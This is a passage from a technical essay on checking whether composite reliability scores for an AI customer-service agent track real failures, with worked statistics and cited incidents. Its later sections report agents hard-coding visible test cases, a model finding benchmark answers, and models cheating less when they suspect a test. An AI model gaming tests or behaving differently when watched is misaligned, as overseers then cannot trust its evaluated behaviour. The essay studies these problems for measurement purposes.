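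Some changes happen without the operator's knowledge, because the model runs on someone else's servers or the harness updates itself. MarginLab always tests the latest release of Claude Code, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. This is the right way to measure what customers get, but a fall in the pass rate could come from the model, the harness or the servers. Willison (2026) notes that in April 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to three faults in the harness and none in the models. Recording the version of every component with every run takes almost no effort and helps narrow down the cause.

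A control agent can further narrow down the cause of a fall. The shop could run the same probes on an open-weight model that it hosts itself and never updates. If both agents' scores fall in the same week, the likely cause is the test environment, such as a changed order tool or a fault in the test database. If only the live agent's score falls, the cause is probably in the agent or its provider's service. The control's score is also noisy, so an alarm based on the difference between the two scores takes longer to trigger than one based on the live agent alone. The control is therefore most useful after an alarm, when the operator has to decide where to look for the cause.

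## How can one check that the score tracks the agent's reliability?

A score can be precise and up to date and still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its operator takes it to measure. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) explains construct validity, the broadest form, as whether a test captures the real-world phenomenon it is meant to measure. Several kinds of evidence help establish it. Content validity is how well the test covers what it is meant to measure. The shop's four probes, for example, don't cover customers who come back to a conversation an hour later. A score has criterion validity if it agrees with an outcome that matters in its own right, such as refunds paid against policy, and predictive validity if it agrees with later outcomes. Convergent validity means that the score agrees with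 other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity means that it doesn't simply follow something else, such as the speed of the order server.

AI benchmarks often lack this evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found widespread gaps in construct validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often rank models quite differently. It also points out that checking a new benchmark against an old one has a weakness, because few old benchmarks have been validated.

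The strongest check is to change the agent deliberately and see whether the score responds, because the operator knows what changed and when. Using the score to predict failures in real use is the only check that involves real customers, but the results are harder to interpret because many things change at once. Trying the score on unfamiliar probes is the weakest check, because it compares tests with other tests.

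### Make the agent worse on purpose

The operator copies the agent into a test environment and makes one harmful change at a time, such as a weaker model, less reasoning or a broken tool. They also mix in harmless changes, such as a new greeting or a move to an identical server. Whoever reads the chart shouldn't know which change is running. For each harmful change, the operator records whether the score triggered an alarm and after how many days. The operator also records the share of harmless changes that triggered an alarm.

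The table applies this to the shop's usage-times-cost score and the CUSUM chart from the previous section (h = 0.182). The new pass rates are invented, and the delays are calculated for normally distributed daily scores.

| Change | Effect on pass rates | Fall in score | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | A 0.95, B 0.80, C 0.85, D 0.50 | 0.096 | 3 days |
| Less reasoning | C 0.90 | 0.037 | 10 days |
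| Recovery from timeouts broken | D 0 | 0.006 | 7 months |
| New greeting | None | 0 | 2 years (false alarm) |

In the third row, the agent has completely lost one of its four abilities, but the composite barely changes because probe D has less than 1% of the weight. That is arguably correct for a score that tracks losses, which rise only from 0.644 to 0.714 units per request. The operator would still want to know about the lost ability, and probe D's own result of 0 passes in 20 would make it obvious on the first day.

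Degrading the agent in steps gives better evidence than injecting a single severe fault. If the refund tool fails on 5%, 10% and then 20% of calls, the score should fall further each time. Testing only a few faults also leaves the detection rate uncertain. If an operator injects five faults and detects all five, the 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate runs from 57% to 100%.

These checks work only if the baseline agent works reasonably well. Boston and colleagues planted five types of error in the documents that their simulated auditing system had to check. The results for these documents were indistinguishable from those for clean ones, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together masked the difference. Similarly, an agent that already fails a probe on every run can't do worse on it.

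Some companies also run this kind of test on live traffic. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes a controlled experiment with real users that removed the semantic search tool from Cursor's coding agent. The tool mattered most for questions about large codebases. A shop could hardly risk forbidden refunds to real customers in such an experiment, so it has to rely on the test environment for its most expensive failures.

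The operator can inject only the faults that somebody has thought of, and more repetitions can't fix this limitation. A suite with a refund probe, for example, will naturally detect a broken refund tool. Real faults with known dates are therefore valuable.

### Three faults in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives dates and causes for the three harness faults behind the complaints of spring 2026.

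| Dates | Change | Why internal evaluations didn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | They showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| March 26 to April 10 | A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| April 16 to April 20 | A new instruction limited the length of answers | The evaluations in use showed no drop |

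Anthropic made the first change deliberately, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that internal evaluations caught none of the three problems, but according to Anthropic, they did show slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. The company misjudged how much that loss mattered to users, which no test of the agent alone could have shown.

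The second change was meant to save money and time when a user returned to an old session. The software should have cleared the old reasoning once, but it did so on every later turn. The agent therefore kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments, one of which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, made it harder to reproduce. Once the investigation began, finding the cause took more than a week.

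The third change passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure each one's effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction. In a large set of evaluations, one can fall by chance, but a similar drop on two models makes that explanation less likely.

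That drop could easily have gone unnoticed in a composite. Suppose a composite averages ten evaluations equally, and one falls by 3 points while the others stay the same. The composite falls by 3/10 = 0.3 points. If each evaluation has a standard error of 1 point, the composite's standard error is 1/√10 = 0.32 points. The fall is then three standard errors in the evaluation itself but only about one in the composite, so an operator who looks only at the composite has much weaker evidence of it.

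An overall success rate can also hide a fault that affects few requests but many users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure bugs in August and September 2025, one of which sent some requests to the wrong servers. At first it misrouted about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, so even if all of them had failed, the overall success rate would have dropped by no more than 0.8 points. The share rose to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the incident, and some had many, because later messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

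In that case too, the evaluations missed what users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result gives full credit for a recovery, even though the user has waited longer and may have had to step in.

Based on the second Claude Code fault, the shop could add a probe in which the simulated customer asks for a refund, leaves for 61 minutes and then returns with the order number. None of the four existing probes would detect an agent that forgets its reasoning after a pause, however often the operator ran them.

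### What the public trackers showed

On April 6, 2026, while the first two faults were active, the MarginLab tracker still rated Claude Code's performance "Nominal", according to StanAngeloff in the Hacker News discussion *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), dated a day later, reports the same status. The same tracker had flagged a decline in January.

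It is unsurprising that the tracker reported no decline. The idle-session bug would not affect a benchmark task that starts fresh and runs without a break. The lower reasoning effort should have affected the task, unless the tracker set the effort level itself. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* notes that the April 7 correction also applied to customers who pay by usage, so a tracker with that kind of account was not automatically exempt. But even over four weeks, the tracker's published threshold was 2.3 points, so it could easily have missed a small fall.

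The third fault had almost no chance of showing up. It lasted four days, or about 200 runs at 50 a day. With a pass rate near 55% and an exactly known baseline, a change over 200 runs has to reach 6.9 points to be significant. A true fall of 3 points would produce a significant result about one time in seven. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 2,200 runs, or 43 days. The fault also arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so there were no earlier results for that model to compare against.

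Brown reports that Opus 4.7 had a steady month on the other public tracker and doesn't mention a sudden change when the instruction was removed. The 14-day baseline included the four faulty days. If the pass rate was 3 points lower on those days, a 14-day average would be about 0.9 points too low, which would make a later fall slightly harder to detect.

BridgeBench, a test of how often models make things up, produced a much more dramatic result. On April 12, its operator announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof that Anthropic had degraded the model. According to VentureBeat, the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first result used six tasks and the second used 30. On the six tasks the two runs had in common, the score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%. (The 83.3% and the 87.6% both describe the first run on six tasks, so they presumably measure different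 things.) By April 12, Anthropic had fixed the first two faults and had not yet introduced the third. The reported drop was therefore largely due to the change of tasks, which is the kind of harmless change that a fault-injection test should include.

The best evidence of trouble came from real use. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching before it acted to editing straight away. Her analysis measured conduct in long, complicated sessions, which a pass rate on short tasks doesn't cover. But her analysis has its own problems. The decline she found began in February, before the first of the three faults. On February 9, Anthropic had changed how the model decides when to think. It had also begun to hide some of the reasoning she used to estimate how deeply the model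 thought.

Knowing when a problem began is not enough to isolate a cause either. On March 26, the day the idle-session bug shipped, a network problem began causing errors on the same models, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026). Comparing pass rates before and after that day would have mixed the effects of the two problems.

### Predict next week's failures

The second check uses the score from one period to predict field failures in the next. The operator fixes the probes, weights and formula in advance, writes down a forecast every Sunday and compares it with the following week's failures. The records of those failures must not depend on the probes. The operator uses the usage-weighted score to forecast the number of failures and the version weighted by usage times cost to forecast losses.

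At 100 requests a day, the shop's usage-weighted score of 0.956 predicts 0.044 × 700 ≈ 31 failures a week. One can then compare forecasts with results using several measures, each suited to a different use.

| Measure | What it compares | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Predicted and actual failure rates | Setting a release threshold |
| Brier score | Each forecast with its outcome | Choosing between forecasting methods |
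| Rank correlation | The order of agents by score and by field failures | Choosing a supplier |
| Correct decisions | Release decisions based on the score and decisions made with hindsight | Deciding on releases |

Checking calibration takes time, because the weekly number of failures varies by about 5 either way even if the forecast is perfect. Over ten weeks, the shop expects 308 failures with a standard deviation of 17. If it records 400, the score overstates the agent's reliability, and the true failure rate is closer to 5.7% than 4.4%.

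The Brier score here is the average squared error, not subtracted from 1 as in the Princeton study, so lower is better. If the shop forecasts a 4.4% chance of failure for every request, and that is the true average, its Brier score is 0.0421. Forecasting the true failure rate for each of the four kinds of task lowers the score to 0.0397. This improvement is only 6% because most requests succeed whichever forecast the shop uses. A score as low as 0.04 is therefore little evidence of a good forecast until the operator compares it with the score of a constant forecast.

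The composite also has to forecast failures more accurately than simpler measures do. For the shop, these are last week's field failure rate, the long-run failure rate and the unweighted share of probe runs that pass. Last week's field failure rate is a surprisingly good predictor. If the agent is stable and the shop records every failure, a forecast from last week's field failures has a typical error of 7.5 failures, compared with 8.7 for a forecast from last week's probes. The probes do worse because 560 runs, spread evenly over four tasks, provide less information about the average request than 700 real requests do.

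Probes should have the advantage over field failures just after a change. If the shop installs a new version on Sunday night, last week's failures describe the old version, but the operator could already have spent days probing the new one. The fairest comparison therefore reports the weeks after a change separately. A score that does better only in those weeks is still useful, because that is when the shop has to make decisions.

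### PROXIMA and the always-release rule

Companies that run online experiments have a similar problem. They want to know whether a change will keep customers for months but must decide within days, so they use a quick measure as a proxy. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes a score for how well a proxy supports such decisions. For the shop, each new version of the agent would be one experiment, the change in the composite the proxy effect, and the change in field success over the following months the long-term effect.

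The method has three components. *C* is the correlation ρ between proxy effects and long-term effects across experiments, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Directional accuracy (DA) is the share of experiments in which both effects have the same sign. The fragility rate (FR) is the share of customer groups in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction to the overall long-term effect.

C = (ρ + 1)/2

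R = 0.6 × C + 0.2 × DA + 0.2 × (1 − FR)

Amudala tested this on advertising data from Criteo, with site visits as the quick measure and purchases as the slower one. With ρ = 0.42, DA = 1.00 and FR = 0.13, R is 0.426 + 0.2 + 0.174 = 0.80. On data from the video service KuaiRec, the best proxy scored 0.62. Decisions based on the proxies matched those based on the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time, averaged over the two datasets.

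That agreement shows very little, because almost every change was worth releasing. In hindsight, releasing was right in all 50 Criteo experiments and in 29 of the 30 on KuaiRec. A rule that always releases would have been right 100% and 96.7% of the time, the same as the best proxies. The experiments were also artificial. The 50 on Criteo are random slices of a single advertising trial, so the true effect is the same in each, and the correlation across them reflects chance variation rather than the proxy's ability to distinguish good changes from bad.

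R also scores weak proxies generously. A proxy unrelated to the outcome scores 0.5 because it gets the direction right half the time. One of the Criteo proxies had a correlation of −0.16 with the long-term outcome and still scored 0.65, more than the best proxy on KuaiRec, because the effects on the proxy and the outcome were both positive in every experiment.

The shop would need to change the fragility rate before using it. Suppose a new version helps most customers but harms those who write in Spanish, and the composite correctly falls for that group. PROXIMA would count the group as fragile because the group's proxy moved in the opposite direction to the overall result. Comparing each group's proxy with that same group's outcome would fix this.

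The shop can borrow the idea of testing decisions from PROXIMA, provided the history includes bad releases. Suppose 16 of the last 20 versions turned out well and 4 badly. Always releasing would have been right 80% of the time. A score that would have approved 15 of the good versions and stopped 2 of the bad ones would have been right 85% of the time, only slightly better. The operator should also report that the score missed half of the bad releases.

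Amudala cites a more demanding test in which Netflix researchers used 200 real A/B tests (experiments that randomly assign users to the old or new version) with 1,098 test arms. Predictions from the first 14 days were 95% consistent with outcomes after 63 days, but their precision for launch decisions was 79%, so about one in five recommended launches was a mistake.

### Problems with field data

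Unreported failures can make an accurate score look wrong. Of every 1,000 requests, the shop's agent fails 44, including 4 forbidden refunds that it pays out. Suppose customers report half of the other 40 failures but never report a refund they didn't deserve, so the shop records 20 failures. If the pass rate on forbidden refunds then falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the agent pays out 12 instead of 4, but the shop still records 20 failures. The composite would correctly fall, but the check would count the drop as a false alarm. The shop can find these failures by having someone review a random sample of all refunds paid, whether or not a customer complained. Privacy rules can make this harder, as Anthropic found in 2025, when its controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

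Another distortion comes from using the score to make decisions. If the shop deploys only agents that score well, it never learns how the others would have done, and the remaining agents differ less from one another. The correlation among them is

r' = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation among all agents and u is the standard deviation of the deployed agents' scores divided by that of all agents. If scores follow a normal distribution and the shop deploys the better half, u is 0.60, and a correlation of 0.70 shrinks to 0.51. A useful score can therefore look mediocre precisely because the shop has used it. Letting rejected agents draft replies that a person checks before sending would supply some of the missing data.

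A change in the mix of tasks, such as the rise in timeouts in the earlier example, can also look like a change in the agent. Comparing predictions with failures separately for each kind of task prevents this confusion.

Finally, weights tuned on a set of failures will seem to predict those same failures. Suppose the shop fits weights for its four probes to 12 weeks of field data, and the probes are unrelated to the failures. The regression will still explain 4/11, or 36%, of the variance on average, a correlation of about 0.6. The operator should fit the weights on earlier weeks and test them on later ones. If the result disappoints and the operator adjusts the weights again, those later weeks no longer count as a test.

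### Try unfamiliar tasks

The third check is to test the score on probes that weren't used to build it. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes three versions, from easiest to hardest. The first sets aside a random part of the existing tasks. According to the paper, passing this version is uninformative, but failing it is damning. The second ranks the agents on all but one kind of task, tests whether the ranking holds on the kind left out, and repeats this for every kind. The third rewrites tasks without changing what they require, for example by renaming a machine, rephrasing a date or adding irrelevant details.

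The second version is informative for the shop even though its two agents are invented. A score built from probes A, B and D puts agent V well ahead of agent W, but V is far worse on probe C. Performance on the other tasks evidently can't replace a test of forbidden refunds.

Patel and colleagues also compare agents' rankings on public and hidden tasks in a competition with 149 teams. The rank correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams in the planning part and −0.13 across 13 teams in the execution part. The 95% interval for the execution result runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so it includes a moderate positive correlation. They call this result only suggestive, but elsewhere in the paper they use it as partial support for their argument that rankings don't transfer.

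Even in the planning part, hidden scores were on average 11.3 points lower than public ones. This fits *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which tested eight agent benchmarks and found that rankings were more stable than absolute scores. A shop that compares suppliers may need only the ranking, but one that applies a release threshold of 0.90 also needs accurate absolute scores and would have to check them separately.

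Patel and colleagues suggest a composite that combines an agent's average result with penalties for uneven scores and for unstable ranks on unfamiliar tasks. They would choose its weights to maximise the correlation with ranks on those same unfamiliar tasks. This has the same problem as tuning on field data, so the formula would need to be tested on another set of tasks.

### Fifteen agents prove little

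All of these checks become unreliable with only a few agents. To find a 95% interval for a correlation r across n agents, one first transforms it:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.5 and n = 15, z is 0.549 and its standard error is 0.289. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −0.017 and 1.115, which transform back to a 95% interval for the correlation of −0.02 to 0.81. A measured correlation of 0.5 could therefore come from a score that is nearly useless or from one that is very good.

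| Number of agents | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 15 | −0.02 to 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

The formula assumes independent agents, so fifteen versions of one agent, or fifteen agents built on three models, provide less information than the table implies. Higher correlations give narrower intervals. *AgentVQA* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.895 across 12 models between its spatial planning tasks and another benchmark, which gives an interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.97. That is good evidence that the two benchmarks agree, but neither measures results in real use.

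Field data usually cover even fewer agents. Greptile's *April 2026 update* (2026), from a company that sells code review software, reports how often teams reverse changes written by coding agents after accepting them. The rates per 1,000 accepted changes were 1.19 for Codex, 1.80 for Claude, 3.41 for Cursor's background agent and 3.50 for Devin. These rates measure failure in the field and are based on more than 240,000 changes, but they cover only four agents. A test that ranked the four at random would match their order one time in 24. The order of the last two is also uncertain, because Cursor's rate comes from about 25 reversals. Teams may also give the agents different kinds of work.

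### Comparisons with real use

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 compare agents' test scores with results outside the test, and none of those described here checks a composite score from repeated probes against later failures in deployment. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) concludes that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against outcomes in deployment.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares automatic test results with the judgment of project maintainers. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by that figure. After this adjustment, the acceptance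 rate was still 24 percentage points lower than the automatic pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

The gap affects the level of the score more than its usefulness for comparing agents, but it varied between models. GPT-5's changes had more code quality problems than those of Anthropic's models, so subtracting 24 points from every score would not make the scores comparable. The study is also a limited picture of real use because the maintainers' decisions were hypothetical, the agents could not respond to comments, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

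*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared benchmark scores with ratings from people working with a coding agent. When the agent's model changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet, the changes in users' ratings and benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.66 across kinds of task. When it changed from Claude 4 Sonnet to GPT-5, the correlation was −0.11. This exploratory analysis suggests that a benchmark that predicts users' reactions to one upgrade may not predict their reactions to the next.

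Cursor takes the tasks in its internal suite from its engineers' real sessions. It claims that rankings on this suite follow measures from live use more closely than rankings on public benchmarks do, but Jain's report does not give the correlation. The company replaces tasks every few months to keep up with how developers use agents, which makes long-term comparisons harder.

In research outside the field of AI agents, high scores on medical examinations did not predict how well language models handled real clinical records, according to *Gold vs. Translation* (2026).

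Evidence is scarce partly because many teams with field data have no test scores to compare it with. In the case studies of *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of teams evaluated their agents with A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring rather than a fixed set of test tasks.

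## What can make a good score mislead?

A composite can pass all of these checks when the operator introduces it and still become misleading with use. Developers who see the same four probes every day may improve the agent on those probes but not on real work. The agent may recognise a probe as a test and behave differently than it does with customers. The most damaging failures may be so rare that the probes never trigger them.

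### Fitting the agent to the probes

A suite's score can mislead even when nobody cheats. Suppose the shop's developers write ten versions of the agent's instructions, test each for one day and keep the one with the highest usage-times-cost score. If all ten are equally good, with a true score of 0.940, the winner will still score about 0.99. About a third of one-day tests have no failures on probe C (0.95^20 = 0.36), and the developers have picked the luckiest of ten tests. If they test the winner again, its score will average 0.940.

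Retesting doesn't help once the agent's instructions fit the probes themselves, which statisticians call overfitting. If a developer notices that the agent fails probe C when the simulated customer mentions a damaged box, they might add a line about damaged boxes to the instructions. The pass rate on C could rise from 0.95 to 1.00 and the composite from 0.940 to 0.977, while customers with other excuses get forbidden refunds as often as before.

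*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the resulting gap can be when coding agents build other agents. In ten of its 25 tasks, the coding agent had to build a complete agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, from a written requirement. It could submit its work repeatedly and got scores and feedback on two example cases. The researchers then froze the result and ran it on six unseen cases. Eleven of the 50 runs ended development with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but the agents delivered in those runs averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

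Overfitting doesn't explain all of that drop. The unseen cases deliberately covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out, so some agents may have failed because the builder never implemented those parts. (One of the eleven had simply hard-coded its two examples.)

Five other tasks allow a cleaner comparison because their visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. In these tasks, the coding agent had to improve a working agent. The average gain was 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. Some of the difference is luck, as with the ten versions, because the researchers kept the submission with the best visible score. But they also found code written for the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs. In one of those runs, the improved agent used keywords to send tasks to ready-made procedures for the kinds of task in the visible cases. It gained 59.4 points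 on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones.

An agent can also adapt to a suite without a developer's help. Benchmark answers leak onto the web through papers, blog posts and code repositories, where an agent with a search tool can find them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised the benchmark and obtained its answers. If the shop's agent kept notes between sessions, it wouldn't need the web, because it gets the same probe 20 times a day. The operator should clear the agent's memory between runs and store the marking rules where its tools can't reach them.

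### Hidden, fresh and retired probes

The usual defence is to keep some probes hidden from the developers and compare the agent's results on hidden and visible ones, as in the checks on unfamiliar tasks described earlier. Hidden probes also become less useful with repeated use. If the developers choose among ten versions by their hidden score, they pick the luckiest version just as before, and over time they fit the agent to the hidden probes. The shop could use the hidden probes only for release decisions and tell the developers only whether a version passed, but then a developer whose version failed would have little idea what to fix.

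New variants of a probe make memorised details useless, but they vary in difficulty. Suppose the pass rates of different wordings have a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the earlier example of ten refund probes. Swapping one wording of probe C for another then typically changes its pass rate by 7 points and the usage-times-cost score by 5, even though the agent is the same. If the shop instead spreads probe C's runs over ten wordings and replaces one a month, each replacement moves the score by about half a point. After ten months, all the original wordings have been replaced, and the replacements have typically shifted the score by a total of 1.7 points.

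When a probe changes, the operator has to decide what to do with its old results. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* proposes version numbers for tasks, with three levels of change:

| Change to the task | What happens to old results |
|---|---|
| No meaningful effect on scores | Reuse them |
| New marking rule only | Regrade the saved output |
| New environment for the agent | Run the agents again |

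If the shop had kept the agent's messages, it could regrade them under a stricter rule on what counts as a reason for refusing a refund. If the provider has withdrawn an old agent's model, the shop can't run that agent again, and the chart needs to show a break.

Terminal-Bench also favours dropping tasks that have become too easy. That suits a benchmark meant to find the limits of what agents can do. Some easy probes are worth keeping in a reliability suite, because a sudden failure on one is a clear sign of trouble. Dropping them also lowers the score. Without probe A, the shop's equal-weight score would fall from 0.883 to 0.850.

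### Building new probes from failures

Real failures are a natural source of new probes, but turning one into a fair test is harder than it looks. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, automated the process. They start from a benchmark task that the agent has failed. A language model builds a new version with a different setting but the same required outcome, and the version has to pass three checks:

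- A reference solution succeeds and doing nothing fails.
- The code that marks the result doesn't depend on anything hidden or external.
- A separate reviewing agent finds no shortcuts, missing requirements or leaked answers.

The first check rejected 349 candidates in 1,451 rounds of building, and the review rejected another 638, so about two thirds of the rounds produced nothing usable. The most common defect, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. A reference solution can't expose that defect because it doesn't use the shortcut. Terminal-Bench recommends testing for shortcuts directly by instructing an agent to cheat and confirming that it fails.

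Next, Huang and colleagues test whether the failure extends beyond the original task. A model proposes a cause, and the system builds at least three "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, data or format. Suppose the shop's agent paid a forbidden refund after a customer claimed that a manager had approved it. In the siblings, a customer could make the same claim to request a discount, a free replacement or a change of address. If the error recurs in at least two thirds of the siblings, the system classifies it as a behaviour of the agent.

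Of the 94 explanations that were tested on three or more siblings, 20 met that standard, 26 recurred less often and 48 did not recur. A probe copied from a single incident may therefore test a quirk of that incident. Some of the 48 may still describe real weaknesses, because an error that occurs in one run in ten has a 39% chance of not appearing in nine runs, three on each of three siblings.

Probes made from past incidents can't measure average reliability. In a comparison on five environments selected to tell agents apart, failure rates ranged from 22% to 94%. The shop could run these probes separately to check for known weaknesses and leave them out of the composite score.

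### When the agent recognises the test

Probes differ from real requests in ways that a language model can detect. For example, the simulated customer may write in unusually tidy sentences, and the test database may contain only a few orders.

Current models are good at telling test conversations from real ones when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 746 test and real conversations. The chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within each company's family of models, the newest scored highest.

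Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge whether its own records came from tests. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the runs from each kind of conventional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Much of what identified the tests was their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

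Recognising a test distorts a score only if the agent then acts differently, and the evidence on whether agents do is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls tentative, that put two Claude models in an environment that tempts an agent to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The newer model's cheating rate was therefore 23 points lower than the older one's without the line and 46 points lower with it. If this held more widely, a suite that is easy to recognise could double the apparent benefit of an upgrade.

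Other results are weaker or point the other way. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found that three open-weight models were less often unsafe in runs where their reasoning mentioned a possible test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24% of those runs and 39% of the others. Suspicion need not be the cause, since obvious hazards might both arouse suspicion and be easier to refuse. *SayDo* reports no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested.

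Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large effect, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the success rate in opposite directions. What an agent thinks a test is for may therefore matter more than whether it knows it is being tested. For example, the shop's agent might mistake probe B, a legitimate refund, for a test of its firmness and refuse to pay.

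Developers' own reports leave unclear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 links test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. Cheema criticises the card for giving almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model said too often that it was in a test.

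For a score, the consequence is easy to calculate. Suppose the shop's agent refuses 95% of forbidden refunds when it suspects a test and 85% when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in 99% of probe runs and 5% of real conversations. Then

pass rate on probe C = 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.85 = 0.949

pass rate with customers = 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.855

The usage-times-cost score would be 7 points too high, and more probe runs would make it more precise without removing that error. The score could still trigger alarms if the gap stayed constant, but results from the two Fable models suggest that an upgrade can change the gap.

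### Probes from real traffic

The best way so far to make tests harder for a model to recognise is to build probes from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. On three measures, the rates of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

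The results also predicted behaviour after release reasonably well. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts, on the categories both covered. The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones, which is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones but not to check a pass rate to within a few points. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, and it underestimated the rate of one misbehaviour by a factor of 21.

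Replaying a whole task is also harder than replaying one reply, because the new agent may call a tool that the old one didn't, and someone then has to supply the result. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools in internal coding work. When that model could consult the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool results and read-only services, a judge picked the imitation as the real run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%.

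The shop could build probes from the openings of real refund conversations, changing the names and restoring a copy of the order database from that day. It would have to refresh these probes as customers' habits change, which would make scores harder to compare, as any new variant does. It could also measure how often the agent mentions a test in probe runs and in live conversations, a check that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies to its model. A higher rate in probe runs is a warning that the agent may recognize them as tests, but equal rates prove little, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

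### One score, very different risks

Even an accurate composite score can be consistent with a wide range of rates for the most costly failure. These three agents have the same pass rates on A and D as the shop's current agent, and all have the same usage-times-cost score.

| Agent | Pass rate on B | Pass rate on C | Score | Forbidden refunds paid in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.940 | 0 |
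| Present | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.940 | 146 |
| Generous | 1.00 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 219 |

The scores match because the average loss is 0.644 units per request for each agent. A gate on probe C would separate the agents, but a gate works only for failures that appear in the tests.

Suppose the current agent can also make a much worse mistake, refunding a customer's entire order history, for a loss of 10,000 units. If that happens once in a million requests, it adds 0.01 units to the average loss per request. If it happens once in 10,000, it adds 1 unit, more than all other failures together. None of the four probes tests for this mistake, so the score is 0.940 either way. At the higher rate, a shop with 100 requests a day would see the mistake about once every 100 days.

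### How many clean runs are enough?

Adding a probe for this mistake would help less than one might hope. After 20 clean runs, as calculated earlier, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate f is still about 14%. For n independent clean runs, the bound comes from the same equation:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

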